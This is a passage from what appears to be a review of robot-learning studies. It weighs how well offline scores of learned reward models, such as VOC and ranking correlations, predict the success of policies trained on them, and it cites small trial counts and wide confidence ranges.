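Ma and colleagues provide the main robot evidence for VOC. They used generative value learning to weight the actions in demonstrations of seven two-armed tasks, then compared the resulting policies with plain imitation. The weighting raised success on four tasks, all with a VOC of at least 0.43, and made no difference on a fifth. It lowered success on the two tasks with a VOC below 0.2, where progress was hard to see from the overhead camera. Across all seven, the correlation between VOC and the change in success works out at about 0.82, although each success rate comes from only ten trials. All the tasks used the same model, so the result supports using VOC to decide whether a given model suits a task and camera.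 It doesn't show that the model with the highest VOC gives the best reward, and on RRM-Bench-1K the clock would have had the highest VOC.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison, testing five versions of Robometer on three real tasks with 20 trials of each trained policy. For their offline test, they used 250 attempts by two other policies, each graded by people for partial success. A reward's ability to rank those attempts had a correlation of 0.40 with the success of the policy trained on it, and its ability to separate successes from failures had a correlation of 0.24. Neither correlation is statistically significant. With 15 pairs, the 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.75.

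Thiruvenkadam and colleagues' rewards were also more alike than those in Lee and colleagues' simulation. Four of the five were adapted versions of the same model, and the offline test had been used to choose how much data to adapt each one with, which leaves less variation for an offline score to predict. Only the original Robometer on cup stacking did poorly on both offline measures, and in that case training had made the policy worse.

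The robot trials thus mainly support using offline scores to reject a bad reward before training, with much weaker support for using them to choose among good ones. The evidence for position correlation and for Luo and colleagues' comparison of failure scores before training comes from simulation.
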